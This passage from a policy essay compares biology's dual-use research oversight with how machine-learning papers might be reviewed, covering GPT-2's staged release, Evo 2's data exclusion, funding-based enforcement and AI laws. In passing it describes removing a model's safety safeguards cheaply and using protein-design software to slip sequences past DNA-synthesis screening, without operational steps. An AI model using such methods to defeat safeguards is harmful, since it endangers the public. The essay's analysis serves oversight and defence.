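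OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematics papers is a useful test of what happens when results arrive faster than people can check them, though little pure mathematics is dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, but no comparable program can verify that a method is safe to publish.

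The errors people found were also much easier to deal with than a dangerous result. Mint, citing the news site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Withdrawal repairs most of the damage from a false proof but very little of the damage from a working attack. OpenAI also promised to leave earlier versions public when it corrected a manuscript, which is good practice for mathematics but would be dangerous for a paper that describes an attack.

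In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them. That advice is sensible for a field whose main worries are credit and correctness, but a dual-use reviewer might want a delay and fewer details. Machine learning conferences would have to tell authors which expectations apply to which papers.

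Mathematicians are also starting to use such tools. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of the increase may reflect more honest disclosure. If machine learning follows the same course, projects like the students' could soon take less than six weeks.

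### A proposal stage for machine learning

Two parts of machine learning research resemble a biology proposal. One is a large training run, which can take months to plan and costs so much that somebody has to approve the budget. The other is a planned hazardous evaluation, in which researchers try to bring out a dangerous ability to see whether a model has it.

Before a large training run, reviewers can find out how much computing power the developer will use, what data the model will learn from and what the developer plans to do with it. They can't yet test the model, so they would probably help most by agreeing on stopping rules with the developer. For example, the developer could promise to test the model at set points during training and to pause if it passes a certain biology test. That would combine a proposal review with the duty to halt used in biology, and it would settle the rule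 before the developer had a valuable model it wanted to release.

The waiting time would be a serious obstacle because the median lead is seven weeks, and a company that accepted a 90-day delay alone could easily lose its place to a competitor. It could avoid some of the delay by starting the review while it prepared its data and hardware. Without this overlap, companies would have good reason to refuse review unless their rivals had to wait too.

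A plan for a hazardous evaluation is easier to judge, because it names the ability the researchers are looking for. Reviewers could ask whether a harmless substitute would answer the same question, which computer the test will run on, and who will see the output. Reviewers would have had time to assess the drug-discovery experiment, for example, because the researchers planned it in advance for a conference.

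Reviewing every such test separately would be a mistake. Safety teams often repeat an evaluation each time a model changes, and a 90-day wait could delay the discovery of a danger until after the model's release. Separate reviews would also burden the people who look for dangers most, while a developer that never tested its model would have nothing to submit. A committee could instead approve a protocol once, along with its limits on storage and access, and review it again only if the team wanted to change the target or relax the precautions.

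The main objection to both kinds of review is that much important work needs neither a large training run nor a hazardous evaluation. The students used a model someone else had trained, and a researcher with a cheaper training method may test it only on small models. Finding a sentence that defeats a chatbot's safeguards requires only an account. The students' experiment was arguably a hazardous evaluation, but they probably wouldn't have thought of it that way, and a rule broad enough to include it would cover most research on attacks.

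Given this objection, review before training could not replace the review of papers, but it would still be useful because the large training runs determine how much harm smaller projects can do. Reviewing a few large runs could reduce the number of worrying papers. The remaining papers would still need a check before release, and for a six-week project that check would have to be finished within days.

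### Whether delay achieves anything

Sceptics can also argue that delay is pointless because another group will soon find the same thing. That happened with the H5N1 work, and in machine learning far more people work on the same problems with the same tools. A committee that holds back one paper might only let a less careful team take the credit.

Epoch AI's comparisons give this argument some support. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

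These figures are an imperfect guide to rediscovery. A developer can catch up on an overall index without finding the same methods, and one that does use the same methods may have read about them. Publication shortens the gap, so the gap doesn't measure how soon a rival would have made the discovery unaided. That is hard to establish, as disputes about credit show. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. The case looks like two independent efforts on the same problem if OpenAI is right, but it is partly copying if the mathematicians are.

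Even if rediscovery is certain, a delay can still buy some time. Suppose that another group is equally likely to publish the same method on any given day, and that this would take *m* days on average. If reviewers hold the first paper for *D* days, the average time before the method becomes public is:

m × (1 − e^(−D/m))

| Average wait for rediscovery (*m*) | Time gained by a 14-day hold | Time gained by a 90-day hold |
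|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11 days | 29 days |
| 120 days | 13 days | 63 days |
| 210 days | 14 days | 73 days |
| 365 days | 14 days | 80 days |

When the average time to rediscovery, *m*, is a month, a 90-day hold gains only 29 days, so most of the authors' wait achieves nothing. A two-week hold would still gain most of its two weeks. The formula assumes that the first paper's existence stays secret. If the students tell a few friends that safeguards are cheap to remove, *m* will probably fall.

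The time gained matters only if somebody uses it. A developer might repair a weakness in two weeks, or at least postpone the release of a new model that shares it. If the affected weights are already public and nobody can repair the copies, the students' delay may protect very few people. Waiting can also do harm, because an attacker who finds the method first has no reason to announce it, and defenders would remain unaware of it while a committee held the paper. Reviewers have little reason to hold a paper unless they can name the person they are waiting for and say what she will do with the time.

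## Risk mitigation and communication plans

Reviewers can put conditions other than delay in a risk mitigation plan. Most of these also have a counterpart in machine learning, and researchers there have already tried several.

### What a plan contained before 2026

The U.S. Government's 2012 policy gave agencies a list of measures to choose from. An agency and a researcher could change the design of the experiment, tighten security, or test whether existing drugs and vaccines worked against whatever the experiment produced. They could also agree on where, when and how fully to publish the research. If these measures were not enough, the agency could request voluntary redactions, classify the research or stop funding it.

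NIH (2013) also asked researchers with DURC projects to send the agency their manuscripts at least 10 business days before submitting them to a journal. It asked for the same notice for conference abstracts, which was sensible because Fouchier had first announced his H5N1 results in a talk. Sharing a manuscript was only a request, but NIH (2014) told universities that under the 2014 policy the agency could make the plan itself a binding term of the award.

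The fullest advice on writing a plan is in NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), an optional guide for universities and researchers. A draft plan had to identify each risk, name a measure against it and explain how the measure would help. For example, a team could work with a weakened strain, or with one that existing drugs can treat. NIH told committees to check that the experiment could still answer the scientific question after such changes.

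Plans also covered monitoring. The university had to review each plan at least once a year, and a committee could name in advance results that would require another review before the work continued. NIH pointed out that the danger could rise or fall over time, since a new treatment might make an old result less worrying and a new technology might make it easier to misuse.

For publication, NIH gave committees a range of options:

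- publish the work as it is;
- publish it with added context, such as its value to public health and the precautions the team took;
- publish it without certain details, and perhaps send those details to selected people;
- share it only with selected people;
- tell nobody.

Adding context to a paper, such as a paragraph about public health, does the least to prevent misuse, because a reader who means harm gets the same method. It may still help officials and journalists understand why researchers did the experiment.

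In a separate decision about timing, the researcher could publish at once or wait for "a clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", such as a change that made the information less dangerous. An agreed endpoint is better than an open-ended delay because everyone knows what they are waiting for. NIH also had reviewers consider whether people would misunderstand or sensationalise the paper, both in full and in a shortened form. Checking the shortened form is important because a paper with obvious gaps can look more alarming than a complete one.

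NIH expected researchers to publish the vast majority of DURC findings and wanted restrictions to be rare. It encouraged committees to consult the funding agency if they thought withholding the results altogether was the only safe course. Even under the 2024 policy, universities didn't have to publish the details of individual plans, so outsiders can't tell how often committees chose the stronger measures.

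### How the 2026 plan differs

The 2026 plan must contain changes to the experiment that ensure nobody does dangerous gain-of-function research, and safeguards to keep it that way. The U.S. government adds that the document is not a plan for allowing such research, or even *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, since agencies may fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after a review, and those are the projects that need a plan. The most sensible reading is that researchers have to change the experiment to remove the danger, and that doing a dangerous experiment carefully is not enough.

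Suppose a virologist wants to know how a virus enters the cells of a new host. Under an older plan, she might have altered the virus itself in a high-security laboratory. The 2026 policy would probably require her to study one of its proteins in isolation, so that she never creates an altered virus.

The safeguards on the government's list are cybersecurity, limits on physical access, controls on transfers of technology and intellectual property, and notice to journal publishers before submission. Notice gives an editor time to find a referee who understands security, but the policy doesn't specify what the editor should do if the referee is worried, and it includes nothing like NIH's range of publication options. Researchers with a safe experiment often have little to withhold, which may be why the drafters left such options out, but a safe experiment can still yield a technique that someone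 else could use on a more dangerous organism.

For machine learning, the older plans are the more useful model, because they also cover who gets the details and when.

### The same measures in machine learning

| In a biology plan | In machine learning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a weakened strain | Leave hazardous data out of training | Someone may train the model on it later |
| Limit access to the laboratory and its materials | Keep weights private or under managed access | One leaked copy is enough |
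| Wait for an agreed endpoint | Delay the release, or release weaker versions first | Another group may release its own version |
| Remove certain details from the paper | Leave out code, prompts or key steps | Experts may fill the gap |
| Share details with selected people | Warn the people affected before publication | There may be nobody who can fix the problem |
| Describe the precautions and the dual-use review | State who reviewed the work and what changed | Authors can write it without a serious review |

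A statement of review takes almost no effort to write, so it should contain something a reader can check. "We considered the risks" is useless because it gives no such detail. A better statement would name the reviewing body, list what its members saw (the paper alone, or the code and weights too) and explain what the authors changed as a result.

Managed access needs more work. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, proposes access tiers based on a tool's risk, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and methods for verifying it. NTI argues that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. That oversight depends on the form of access. A developer can record what people ask a model on its own servers, but it can't monitor somebody who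 has downloaded the weights.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text in plausible prose. The company worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper about the full 1.5-billion-parameter model but at first released only a much smaller version. It also withheld the training data and code.

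| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had made public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between these dates, OpenAI shared larger versions with outside researchers and collected evidence about misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. In a Cornell University study, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. By this measure, the final stage added little to the risk of deception. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely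 on alone.

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights for 264 days, but a close substitute was available after 189. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own version on 22 August 2019. They had assembled a similar dataset and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, by their estimate.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the staged release worked, that GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to anyone, or that people misused it unnoticed. In hindsight, the second explanation looks most likely, because anyone can now run a far better model on a laptop.

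The procedure still had some merit, because the company learned something at each stage before taking the next step, and researchers had time to study detection. But OpenAI never said what findings would lead it to release or withhold the full model, so the plan had no clear endpoint. There was also nobody clearly in a position to defend against misuse. A software company can fix a flaw once somebody reports it, but nobody could send a fix to every person who might read a fake article.

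Withholding the model also drew attention to it. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and some machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. NIH had asked biology committees to consider this kind of sensationalism.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Before training Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025, its developers took a precaution that resembles working with a weakened strain in biology. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria, since these viruses are useful in medicine and much less threatening.

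Excluding some kinds of virus from Evo 2's training data seemed to work at first. The developers reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses and that its predictions about mutations in human viruses were close to guesswork. But they also released the weights, so anyone with the excluded data and enough skill could continue the training.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) tested whether further training could restore abilities missing from Evo 2. After training on sequences from viruses that infect humans, the model made better predictions about other human viruses that it had not seen. It also became better at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that can escape immunity, although it scored only about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training restored some of the missing ability, but not enough to make the model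 reliable.

In *GeneBreaker* (2025), a different group reported getting DNA models, including Evo 2, to produce sequences closely resembling known viruses without retraining. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the known sequences are already in public databases and a resemblance doesn't show that a new sequence would work. Both groups did their tests entirely on computers.

Leaving the data out therefore made misuse harder without preventing it. The model contains little information about human viruses, which limits what a casual user can do with it. A skilled user can put some of that information back but would still have trouble telling a good design from a bad one.

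Exclusion may be harder to undo in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. The two sets of tests are too different to compare directly, but both suggest that developers should try to undo their own exclusions before relying on them.

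The exclusion would also stay effective longer if outsiders couldn't get the excluded data. It is too late to restrict data on most known viruses. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, argues that removing public infectious disease data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm useful research. But most of the data for future biological models doesn't exist yet, so the institutions that produce it could manage access from the start. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes similar controls on a narrow set of pathogen data and would preserve open access in almost every other field. It also recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions, which will be necessary as models change.

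Managing new data seems more promising than filtering each model separately, because one decision about a dataset affects every developer who might want it. Managing data would fail if a laboratory in another country produced the same data and posted it freely.

### The 2025 paper on DNA-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AI could help someone get past this screening. They used publicly available protein-design software to rewrite proteins of concern so that the sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. The screening software did not reliably detect the rewritten versions.

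The project began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all the harmful sequences in their first test passed the screening. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, held up their paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

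Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* describes thousands of variants that the original screening software missed. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the screening providers to develop and deploy updates. The first technical report is dated 27 October 2023, and the paper appeared in *Science* more than 23 months later, on 2 October 2025. According to the trade publication GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

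This is a good result, but the remaining 3% matters because someone who wants to avoid detection will look for the gaps. On the other hand, the sequences were computer predictions, so the team didn't know how many would produce a working protein.

A laboratory with its own synthesis machine can also avoid the companies' checks entirely. In *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, James Diggans, a co-author of the paper, notes that a 2023 executive order, presumably the since-revoked order on AI, encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers.

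The team still had to decide what to do with its data and code, which other scientists might need to check or extend the work. It arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to control access. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard. Approved applicants sign agreements on how they will use it, and the arrangement allows material to be opened up later if it becomes less sensitive.

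In 2012, the plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody had the job of vetting readers. This time, the researchers created that job before they published. Microsoft counts "a modified approach to peer review" among the project's results, and editors at other journals could copy it. They would first want to know how many applicants IBBIS accepts and how long it takes to decide. Neither figure appears to be public.

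### Which plans are likely to work

The screening paper was unusually well suited to this treatment. Only a few companies supplied the software, they had good reason to cooperate, and an update would protect every customer who used it. The dangerous sequences were also easy to separate from the findings. Readers could learn that the checks had a weakness, and how much the updates helped, without receiving them. The list of toxic molecules in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment was separable too.

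The two students who removed a model's safeguards are in a harder position, because warning the developers would protect future models but not the copies people already have. They could reasonably publish how well the method works and which models it affects, and share the code and altered weights only with safety teams that sign an agreement. They could release the code after a fixed date or once the main developers had tested a defence.

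Withholding the code would achieve little if the method is one simple idea that the paper has to explain. A cheaper way to train models raises the same difficulty, and there is no particular defender to warn.

Another problem with managed access to weights is that copies are easy to pass on. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back.

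Some simple arithmetic shows why this was always likely. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Real recipients don't all carry the same risk, and good vetting would lower the overall risk. Still, developers should share downloadable weights with only a small group if a leak would be serious. Letting a larger group query the model on a server is safer, although some research needs the weights themselves.

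### Reproducibility and unequal access

Scientists have long disagreed about such restrictions. When the National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) came out, Harold Varmus, who co-chaired the committee behind the underlying report, said there was "significant debate about whether and how to limit dissemination". Much of the objection concerns reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat a study and check its results.

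In machine learning, small choices in the code or data can change a result, so a paper's description is often not enough to reproduce it. If authors withhold those details, readers can't check the result. This could reward exaggeration. A team could claim to have found a dangerous attack, cite the danger as its reason for withholding the evidence, and get attention even if the attack barely works, because no one else could test it.

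Restricting access also burdens some researchers more than others. IBBIS asks applicants for an affiliation, which a professor can supply more easily than an independent researcher. The four university partners that OpenAI named during the GPT-2 release were all American. A well-known laboratory may get access through a phone call, while a student in a country with few AI researchers may not know whom to ask. NIH told biology committees to consider whether a publication plan distributed its risks and benefits fairly, and machine learning reviewers should do the same.

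Restrictions can also discourage people from doing the research at all. After the H5N1 dispute, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* set out stronger options for Congress, including federal review before publication and licensing of researchers allowed to see the results. It warned that all of these options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

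Defenders of such plans can reply that very few papers would need them. NIH expected biologists to publish almost everything, and most machine learning papers contain nothing worth hiding. A second, weak reply is that AI companies already withhold weights, data and methods for commercial reasons, so researchers are used to results that outsiders can't reproduce. Many researchers consider that secrecy a serious problem, and it isn't harmless just because it is common.

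Checking a result doesn't require giving the materials to everyone. A conference could send the code to two independent groups under an agreement, have them rerun the main experiment and publish their findings alongside the paper. This would expose most exaggerated claims and give readers better evidence than they usually have now, since few conference reviewers rerun any experiments.

The body in charge could also make access fairer by publishing its criteria, deciding within a stated number of days, hearing appeals and accepting a reference from an established researcher in place of an institutional affiliation. It could set a date for reconsidering each restriction, so that material doesn't stay restricted after people have moved on to newer models.

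These measures support verification better than they support progress. Two approved groups can confirm that an attack works, but they can't replace the hundreds of people who might have read the code and improved on it. Some of those people would have built defences. A reviewer who recommends withholding the code has to believe that it would help attackers more than defenders, and she will often have little evidence either way.

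## Enforcement through research funding

In American biology, the main reason for researchers to follow a university committee's mitigation plan has been funding. A university that wants federal grants agrees to follow the government's dual-use policy, and the government can stop paying if it doesn't. Congress has never made it an offence to ignore such a policy.

### What a university agrees to

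*United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) required universities to certify their compliance when they applied for funding, for example by signing the first page of a grant application. NIH applied the policy to new grants and to the yearly instalments of existing ones. A university that discovered a breach had 30 days to report it and explain how it would prevent another.

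The condition applied to research well beyond the project the grant paid for. If a university took federal money for plant genetics while one of its laboratories studied anthrax with a foundation's money, the anthrax work also needed dual-use review, because the university received federal life sciences funding and worked with a listed agent. The university reported the outcome to NIH, which passed the case to a suitable agency. The policy covered foreign institutions only if American money supported the work with the listed agent.

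The U.S. government was more cautious about privately funded work in its 2024 policy, telling agencies to require oversight of it only where they had the legal authority. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, NIH only "strongly encourages" universities to review such projects.

The 2026 policy requires any institution with federal life sciences funding to evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it. But the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research applies only to federal funding. The U.S. government merely encourages institutions to have procedures to prevent and stop such research when it is privately funded. Under a literal reading of the policy, a university could report a privately funded experiment of this kind every year and continue it, although few university lawyers would be comfortable with that.

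| | 2014 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately funded work at a federally funded institution | Covered if it involves a listed agent | Covered where an agency has authority to require it | Institution must evaluate it and report any in the restricted categories |
| Funding at risk | The project and other life sciences research at the institution | The same | Ongoing federal funding, with immediate revocation possible |
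| Exclusion from future funding | Possible, no length given | Possible, no length given | Up to five years |
| False Claims Act | Not named among the sanctions | Not named among the sanctions | Compliance declared material to payment |

Under the 2026 policy, an agency may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by her university. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, but one virologist's mistake could endanger unrelated grants for cancer research. An agency might hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty for a minor breach.

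### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act of 1863 lets the government sue anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception and recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not honest mistakes. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%.

A falsehood counts only if it is "material", meaning it could affect the decision to pay. By January 2027, agencies should have put a clause in every life sciences award in which the recipient confirms that compliance with the 2026 policy is material. The clause doesn't guarantee that the government would win, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. If an agency knew that many universities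 were ignoring a rule and paid them anyway, a court might conclude that the rule wasn't material.

Suppose a researcher receives a $2 million grant after certifying, without reading the definition, that her project is out of scope. If a court found her reckless and treated the whole grant as the government's loss, the damages could reach $6 million before penalties. A colleague who studied the definition, wrote down her reasoning and reached the wrong answer would have a much better defence. The law firm Butler Snow warns in its client guide, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, that these certifications carry significant enforcement risk.

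Universities have reason to take the risk seriously. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a False Claims Act case about falsified data in federal grant applications and reports. A former employee brought the case, which did not involve dual-use research, but a technician who saw her supervisor conceal a dangerous result would have the same incentive to report it.

The law could also make reviews less candid. If a researcher wonders in an email whether her experiment might be dangerous, that email could later help a prosecutor show that she knew it was. She might therefore avoid writing down doubts that a review committee would find especially useful.

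### No known penalties

There seems to be no public record of any agency penalising a researcher or university for breaching a DURC policy. Agencies may have dealt with breaches quietly, since the 2014 policy required universities to report them but did not require anyone to publish the reports. Agencies may also have found few breaches because they rarely looked for them. Either way, researchers deciding how seriously to take the policy had no public example of a colleague losing a grant over it.

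The nearest examples come from the dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan. HHS barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years in September 2023, and EcoHealth Alliance for five years in January 2025. It did so because they had breached grant terms, including by failing to hand over or report information, and not because of DURC review. These cases show that the government can exclude a grant holder, but it excluded EcoHealth nearly seven years after the date EcoHealth gave for reporting the disputed mouse data.

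The rules on possessing select agents are different because they rest on statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that the HHS inspector general can fine any person or organisation that breaks them, whether or not it takes federal money. The select agent programme had 226 registered organisations in 2023. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report laboratory infections and exposures properly. A fine of that size penalises a university without closing unrelated laboratories, so officials can use it more readily than a funding ban.

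### Private money and the Risky Research Review Act

Officials acknowledge the main gap in a footnote to the 2026 policy, which says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. An interagency group will consider further laws or regulations. In the meantime, the government encourages organisations without federal funding to follow similar procedures and warns that refusing could affect their eligibility for funding later. That warning might persuade a biotechnology company that hopes for a federal contract, but it gives the government no leverage over companies that don't want federal funding.

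The gap is fairly large. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. Most of that research is presumably not dangerous enough to fall under the ban, and some of it may receive federal money. The Service also warns that stricter funding rules could push researchers to private companies or other countries.

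The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would give the system a basis in law. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency with nine members appointed by the president, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. The board's decisions on whether an agency could fund high-risk research would be binding, whereas the review body in the 2026 policy only makes recommendations. The act would bar agency staff from trying to influence the board's decisions on research their agency funds.

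Applicants would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their work was high-risk and whether they were doing active research with a select agent. Those who answered yes to either would also have to disclose who funded all their active research. If anyone knowingly lied, an agency would have to refer them for proceedings that could exclude them from federal funding. Officials who knowingly failed to check these statements as the bill requires would face discipline and permanently lose any security clearance. Biology's policies have seldom put such pressure on reviewers.

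The bill's ban on funding high-risk research without the board's approval would start 180 days after the law passed, but the board would have up to 270 days to begin its reviews. Agencies might therefore be unable to fund any of this research for as long as 90 days. The bill also relies partly on named pathogens, which the government stopped using as the main test of scope in 2026.

Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. The Senate homeland security committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 that July. Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim voted against it and that the House of Representatives has a companion bill. The committee had approved a version in the previous Congress by 8 votes to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it, according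 to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025).

The PolicySoup tracker's page *Risky Research Review Act* listed the bill as still on the Senate calendar in June 2026. There is no sign of a floor vote since then, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passed, its board would review federal funding, so most privately funded research would be outside its scope.

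### How much of machine learning a grant condition would reach

This gap is much larger in machine learning. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes more than 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry. The previous edition put the share at nearly 90% for 2024 and about 60% for 2023. These counts depend on which models the compilers consider notable, and they tend to favour large models that only companies can afford, but the trend is too strong to be explained by that choice.

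According to the 2025 edition, universities produced about 85% of AI publications worldwide in 2023 and industry about 7%. This count includes many papers that hardly anyone reads. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that the share of papers at the leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Most papers there still had no industry author in 2020, and many of the 38% also had a university author. The share may well have changed since then.

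There seems to be no current count of how many conference papers depend on a federal grant. Acknowledgements are a poor guide because authors may thank a funder that paid for a student or a computer but not for the experiment. As a rough comparison, Ahmed and colleagues report that American agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI research in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI. The second figure includes much more than research, so the difference in research spending is smaller, though still very large.

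A grant condition that applied only to the funded project would miss the experiment in which two doctoral students found a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards, because no grant paid for it. A condition that applied to all machine learning research at any university that takes federal money, as the biology policies do for life sciences, would cover that experiment. Nearly every major American research university takes such money, so the broader condition could reach a large share of academic papers, including some written jointly with companies.

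Enforcement through research funding would miss much of the most important machine learning research. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI published the scaling laws that helped developers decide how large to make their models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. American officials could not have delayed any of this work by threatening a university's grants.

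The condition wouldn't apply to most foreign universities either. The AI Index lists 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2023, about half involved an American institution and about a third a Chinese one. An independent researcher with a rented processor could also ignore the condition, as could either of the students after graduation.

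Some companies also receive federal money. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which ran the drug-discovery experiment, has received NIH small-business grants. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government could write publication terms into such contracts. But the sums are small compared with what these companies spend on AI, and a company could turn down a contract more easily than a university could give up all its federal grants.

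### Other ways to enforce review

| Lever | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conference and journal rules | Anyone who submits, in any country | Papers, but not their preprints |
| Terms for public computing | Researchers who use the computers | Papers and models, if the terms include both |
| US export controls | Anyone who exports controlled items or technology | Mainly chips; published research is exempt |
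| EU AI Act | Providers of models on the EU market | Models |
| California and New York laws | Developers of the largest models | Models |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Company controls |

Conference and journal rules come closest to what a dual-use system for papers would need. They apply equally to a student in Beijing and an engineer at Google, and organisers can enforce them without a new law. In March 2026, ICML's organisers rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, because reviewers linked to those papers had broken an agreement not to use language models in their reviews. They could also reject a paper whose authors hid a misuse risk. But the penalty works only on people who want a conference paper, and even they can post a preprint before review.

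Access to public computing resources could carry conditions, much as a grant does. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives researchers access to computers, data and models supplied by agencies and companies. The operators could require a misuse assessment before they approve a project, and notice before researchers release anything hazardous. Stanford's ethics panel used internal grants in a similar way. These conditions would suit projects that need large computers, but would do little about attacks that need little computing power, because researchers could avoid the assessment by renting a processor for a few hours.

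Export controls can apply to companies that take no public money, and violating them can be a crime. The Dutch government applied them to Fouchier's H5N1 paper, but American export regulations generally exempt published information and research intended for publication. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Such a control would have protected a company's secrets from foreign rivals, but it would not have restricted a paper on how to remove safeguards.

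The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act generally doesn't cover research until a model goes on the market. A company might have to consider a new attack when it assesses its own model, but the Act doesn't regulate whether researchers may publish the attack.

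State laws that regulate large AI developers or particular uses of AI would not reach a university paper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws mostly push companies to disclose more about risks, while a dual-use committee may want authors to withhold some details of their methods. Illinois already regulates uses of AI such as hiring and therapy, and its legislators took up bills on the largest models in 2026.

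Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. It is not legally binding, and a company that breaks it faces embarrassment at most. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). An auditor could ask whether a company reviews its papers for misuse, but the reported terms do not require such a review.

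Of these enforcement methods, only conference and journal rules apply directly to papers from both universities and companies. The laws with serious fines regulate models rather than papers. A government that wanted to fine researchers for publishing a dangerous paper would need a new law, and in the United States that law would soon face a First Amendment challenge.

### Free speech and publication

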